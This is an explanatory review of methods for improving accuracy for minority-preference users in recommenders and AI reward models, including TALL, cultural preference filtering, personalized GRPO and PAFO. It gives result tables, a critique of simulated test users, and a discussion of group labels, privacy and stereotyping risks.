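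The second task used school mathematics problems. The majority wanted short, correct solutions and the minority wanted step-by-step explanations. The table shows the minority's average score. Training on the true preferences gave 0.81 for reviews and 0.42 for mathematics.

| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, shared traits | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, shared traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
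| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Shared traits helped most when the minority was small. In mathematics, separate models did better once the minority reached 15%, as expected when a group has enough data of its own. But MaxMin scored lower with a 5% minority than with a 1% minority, which suggests that results vary a lot between training runs. The researchers simulated both groups, assumed that the group labels were known, and designed the tasks so that the groups shared a trait.

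### Local models for niche users

A recommender can instead give different users different models. Pan, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Mainstream Bias via End-to-End Adaptive Local Learning*, give two reasons for this. Data from people with other tastes can worsen predictions for a niche user. Models also need longer training to serve niche users well. In one run, accuracy peaked after about 60 passes through the data for the most mainstream fifth of users and after nearly 300 for the least mainstream fifth.

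Their system, TALL, trains 100 copies of a recommender and mixes their predictions separately for each user:

share of copy k = e^(1/loss of copy k) / sum over all copies of e^(1/loss)

The loss is the copy's error on some of the user's choices that the researchers kept out of training. With two copies and losses of 1 and 2, the shares are 62% and 38%. To deal with the different speeds, TALL also weights users during training:

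user's weight = 1 + (user's recent improvement − average improvement) / 2α

Negative weights become 0, and α controls how unequal the weights can be. Training therefore gives more weight to people for whom the model is still improving.

The test used film ratings, Yelp reviews and Amazon reviews of CDs. The scores range from 0 to 1 and are the same kind as in the Yandex comparison, but for a list of 20 items.

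| Data and users | One model | Reweighting | One model per user | TALL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, least mainstream fifth | 0.235 | 0.245 | 0.271 | 0.275 |
| Films, most mainstream fifth | 0.455 | 0.453 | 0.466 | 0.473 |
| Yelp, least mainstream fifth | 0.069 | 0.070 | 0.074 | 0.077 |
| Yelp, most mainstream fifth | 0.136 | 0.133 | 0.143 | 0.151 |
| CDs, least mainstream fifth | 0.110 | 0.113 | 0.134 | 0.139 |
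| CDs, most mainstream fifth | 0.160 | 0.153 | 0.177 | 0.201 |

Reweighting raised the niche users' scores by only 2% to 4% and slightly lowered those of the most mainstream users. TALL raised both groups' scores, but on the Yelp and CDs datasets the gap between them grew because mainstream users gained more in absolute terms. On those datasets, TALL reduced mainstream bias if that means better results for niche users, but not if it means a smaller gap.

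On the film data, an ordinary learned mixture scored slightly lower overall than a single model, so having 100 models doesn't by itself explain the gain. TALL needs no demographic labels, and this test used real people. But it has to see some of a person's choices before it can mix the models, so it doesn't solve the cold-start problem.

### Training on disagreements

Another approach selects the data. Oh and colleagues start from a general reward model and adapt it to one country at a time with Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization. For each recorded choice, they calculate the probability that the general model gives to the answer the person chose. They keep the choice only if this probability is below a threshold, such as 0.5, because the general model already predicts the rest. Each remaining choice gets the weight

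weight = e^((score of chosen answer − score of rejected answer) / β), up to a maximum of 1

The scores come from the general model. With β = 1, a chosen answer that scores 1 point below the rejected one gets a weight of 0.37, and one that scores 3 points below gets 0.05. Oh and colleagues reason that a slight disagreement may be a real cultural difference, while an extreme one is more likely to be a mistake or an outlier. But this rule would give little weight to a country's most distinctive preferences even if they were genuine.

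The table gives averages for seven countries, using the real choices of PRISM participants. The last column covers only the choices where they disagreed with the general model.

| Training | All choices | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| General model | 58.6% | 0% |
| All of the country's data | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Filter only | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| Weights only | 61.1% | 18.2% |
| Filter and weights | 62.7% | 40.6% |
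| Filter and weights, tuned | 63.4% | 28.7% |

The general model's 0% follows from how the researchers selected the disagreements. Filtering alone made the model worse than guessing overall, because it learned to contradict the general model even where people agreed with the general model. The tuned version beat ordinary training on the country's data by 1.3 points overall and by about the same on disagreements. With Tülu 3, a newer and larger general model, the tuned version was 1.1 points worse than ordinary training.

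The filter chooses more useful data than random sampling does. In a separate comparison, models trained on the data it kept reached 63.7%, while models trained on an equally large random sample reached 60.3%. The filter also discards about half to two thirds of the data, which reduces the compute needed for training. A test on international opinion surveys showed a larger gain, from 83.0 to 89.7 on a 100-point measure of similarity to people's answers, but it included only four countries, all of them places where the method had already done well. The method needs country labels to train the models and to choose one for each user.

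### Judging answers by a group's own standard

Chatbot training often compares several answers to one request. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), where the "group" is a set of answers and not of people, the model writes the set, a reward function scores it, and training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive:

advantage = (answer's score − average score of the set) / standard deviation of the set

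*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) calculates an answer's advantage using the average and standard deviation of all earlier scores for users in the same preference cluster, instead of those of the set. Suppose an answer scores 0.4 in a set with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Its ordinary advantage is −1. If earlier scores for users in the same cluster average only 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.2, its new advantage is +0.5, because the answer scored higher than answers for these users usually do.

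On MovieLens-1M, where the model had to pick the film a person watched next, accuracy rose from 71.9% to 75.7%. The gap between the best-served and worst-served clusters shrank only from 12.5 to 11.3 points, so the benefit was mostly higher average accuracy. VPL, which infers a vector from a person's choices, reached 75.3%, but its gap was 23.2 points.

Randomly assigned clusters brought no gain, so the way they were formed mattered. Results improved as the number of clusters rose to about 20, and got worse when there were so many that each had too little data. The method needs clusters only during training. For MovieLens-1M, Wang and colleagues built the clusters from user profiles. If those profiles included the age and gender recorded in the dataset, the clusters may partly be demographic groups.

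### PAFO: specialists combined into one model

PAFO, short for Pareto Fairness Optimization, aims to help minority users without making anyone else worse off. Zhao and colleagues define the groups by preference instead of demographics and train the reward model in three steps:

1. They train a personalised reward model on everyone's choices. Its input includes a learned vector for the user and a few of the user's earlier choices. Because most of the data come from the majority, this model serves as the majority's specialist.
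2. They continue training copies of it on each minority group's data, which produces the minority specialists.
3. They take one minority specialist as the starting point for a final model and train it on everyone. For each pair of answers, the specialist for that user's group supplies a probability for the final model to imitate.

Training one model to imitate another is called distillation. The loss in the last step is

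loss = α × (error against the person's choice) + (1 − α) × (error against the specialist's probability)

If α is 0.5 and the specialist gives the chosen answer a 75% chance, the final model's target is halfway between 75% and 100%, or 87.5%. If the specialist gives it a 30% chance, the target is 65%, so a surprising choice has less influence than it would in ordinary training. Group labels determine which specialist is used during training, but the finished model needs only the user's vector and history.

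Zhao and colleagues tested PAFO on two datasets, Personal-LLM and DSP. The table shows the percentage of choices each method predicted correctly.

| Method | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 56.7 | 87.9 | 31.5 | 78.8 |
| VPL | 50.3 | 86.7 | 30.9 | 77.2 |
| GPO | 34.0 | 88.8 | 33.7 | 78.2 |
| P-RLHF | 70.3 | 89.3 | 69.7 | 78.4 |
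| Penalty for unequal results | 71.3 | 90.1 | 69.1 | 79.0 |
| Reweighting | 73.3 | 90.1 | 72.7 | 76.4 |
| PAFO | 75.0 | 91.1 | 74.5 | 78.7 |

PAFO had the highest accuracy for minority users on both datasets. Its accuracy also depended less on how common a user's preferences were. The slope of accuracy on preference support was 0.42 on Personal-LLM and 0.17 on DSP, compared with 0.77 and 0.68 for the standard model.

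Most of PAFO's improvement for minority users comes from P-RLHF, the method it builds on, rather than from the specialists. P-RLHF alone accounts for 13.7 of the 18.3 points that minority users gain on Personal-LLM and 38.2 of the 43.0 on DSP. Adding a weight of between 1.1 and 1.3 for minority users raises these gains to 16.7 and 41.3.

PAFO's lead over reweighting is 1.7 points on each dataset. The minority in Personal-LLM consists of 15 users with 20 test choices each, so the lead is five choices out of 300, which could easily be chance. On DSP, the lead is 26 choices out of 1,500, which is not clear evidence of a real difference either. PAFO's 4.8-point lead over P-RLHF on DSP is harder to attribute to chance.

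The best evidence for PAFO is that it did not lower accuracy for the majority on DSP, whereas reweighting lowered it by 2.0 points compared with P-RLHF. But PAFO didn't improve on the standard model there, scoring 78.72% against 78.76%, a difference of about three choices in 8,500. The comparison also provides little evidence about stronger reweighting, because Zhao and colleagues tried no weight above 1.3 and, among the weights that improved fairness, reported the one that was best for the majority.

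Doing without group labels loses some accuracy. On Personal-LLM, the minority specialist was right for 86.7% of the minority's choices but only 74.5% of the majority's. A system that knew each user's group could use this specialist for the minority and the original model for everyone else, which would be right for 86.7% of the minority's choices and 89.3% of the majority's. PAFO achieves less than a third of the specialist's gain over P-RLHF for the minority.

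### How realistic the PAFO users were

Neither test used real people's preferences. Each of the 100 users in Personal-LLM is a weighted mix of ten existing reward models, and the researchers set the mix so that nearly all the weight usually falls on one model. Most users are therefore near-copies of one of the ten models. For each request, the user chooses the highest-scoring of eight answers over the lowest-scoring one, which leaves out the close decisions that people often face.

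DSP has 500 simulated users, each of whom prefers one of five styles. Academic style is preferred by 60% of users, business style by 25%, and entertainment, literature and plain styles by 5% each. Users always prefer the answer in their own style, so the group label fully determines each user's preference, and a model that stereotyped perfectly would score 100%. No one in the literature group ever wants a plain answer, so the test can't show how PAFO would treat someone who did.

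Both tests also trained and tested on different choices made by the same people. PAFO learns a vector for each user, so the results don't show how well it works for new users. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they did no human audit and assumed that users' preferences don't change.

### When helping a minority costs the majority

The results for TALL and P-RLHF show that accuracy can rise for one group without falling for another. If the original model doesn't use some of the useful information about its users, a better model can be more accurate for everyone. A trade-off between groups appears once the model already uses the available evidence well. In the long-articles example, people from the two groups sometimes leave identical records but have different preferences, so any rule will be wrong about one of them. More evidence about each person, such as the answer to a direct question,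 would then help more than another change to the training.

A measured gain for a small group may be limited to the few members in the training data. PAFO's minority specialist for Personal-LLM learned from 300 choices by 15 users. If two of them had unusual habits, the model could learn those as the group's preferences. Testing on other members of the group would reveal this problem, but testing on new choices by the same 15 users would not. Oh and colleagues kept their training and test participants separate for this kind of test.

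Collecting more data from small groups can reduce the risk of stereotyping, but it may require recording who belongs to them. A record of someone's religion or ethnicity can expose them to harm if it leaks, and grouping users by behaviour can reveal the same information indirectly. The methods differ in how much information about group membership they require.

| Method | Group labels for training | Group labels in use |
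|---|---|---|
| Weights based on accuracy | No | No |
| Worst-case training | No, only a minimum group size | No |
| MaxMin | No, it infers groups from choices | No |
| Shared traits | Yes, or inferred groups | No |
| TALL | No | No |
| Training on disagreements | Yes, country | Yes, country |
| Personalized GRPO | Yes, or inferred clusters | No |
| PAFO | Yes, preference group | No |

A company that trains for the worst case without knowing anyone's group can't check whether a particular minority benefited unless some members of that minority volunteer to disclose their group for an audit.

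### How a group-specific model can create a new stereotype

Suppose a chatbot has 100 users in a small country, of whom 70 prefer formal answers and 30 prefer informal ones. Most users elsewhere prefer informal answers, so a general model predicts "informal" for everyone and is right for 30 of the 100. A model for that country that predicts "formal" is right for 70. An audit by country would record a gain of 40 percentage points, but the new model stereotypes the 30 people whom the general model served well, giving them the wrong style because of where they live.

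Oh and colleagues warn that national averages can hide minorities within a country. They report accuracy for each country as a whole, so their results don't show whether it rose or fell for people who differ from their compatriots. Clustering people by their preferences carries less of this risk, because each person's own choices determine their cluster. But someone who likes the same films as others in a cluster may not like the same jokes. Wang and colleagues note that people near the boundary between clusters may get poor results, and they recommend letting users see their cluster, change it or opt out.

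Removing a model's internal signal of a user's group can reduce stereotyped answers, but it adds no information about what the person wants. It is better to use the country's average as a first guess and let the person's own choices override it. If each informal choice counted as much as a long article did in the earlier example, two would change the prediction from formal to informal. Developers could check this by measuring accuracy separately for the 70 and the 30 before and after a change, and again as each person's record grows.
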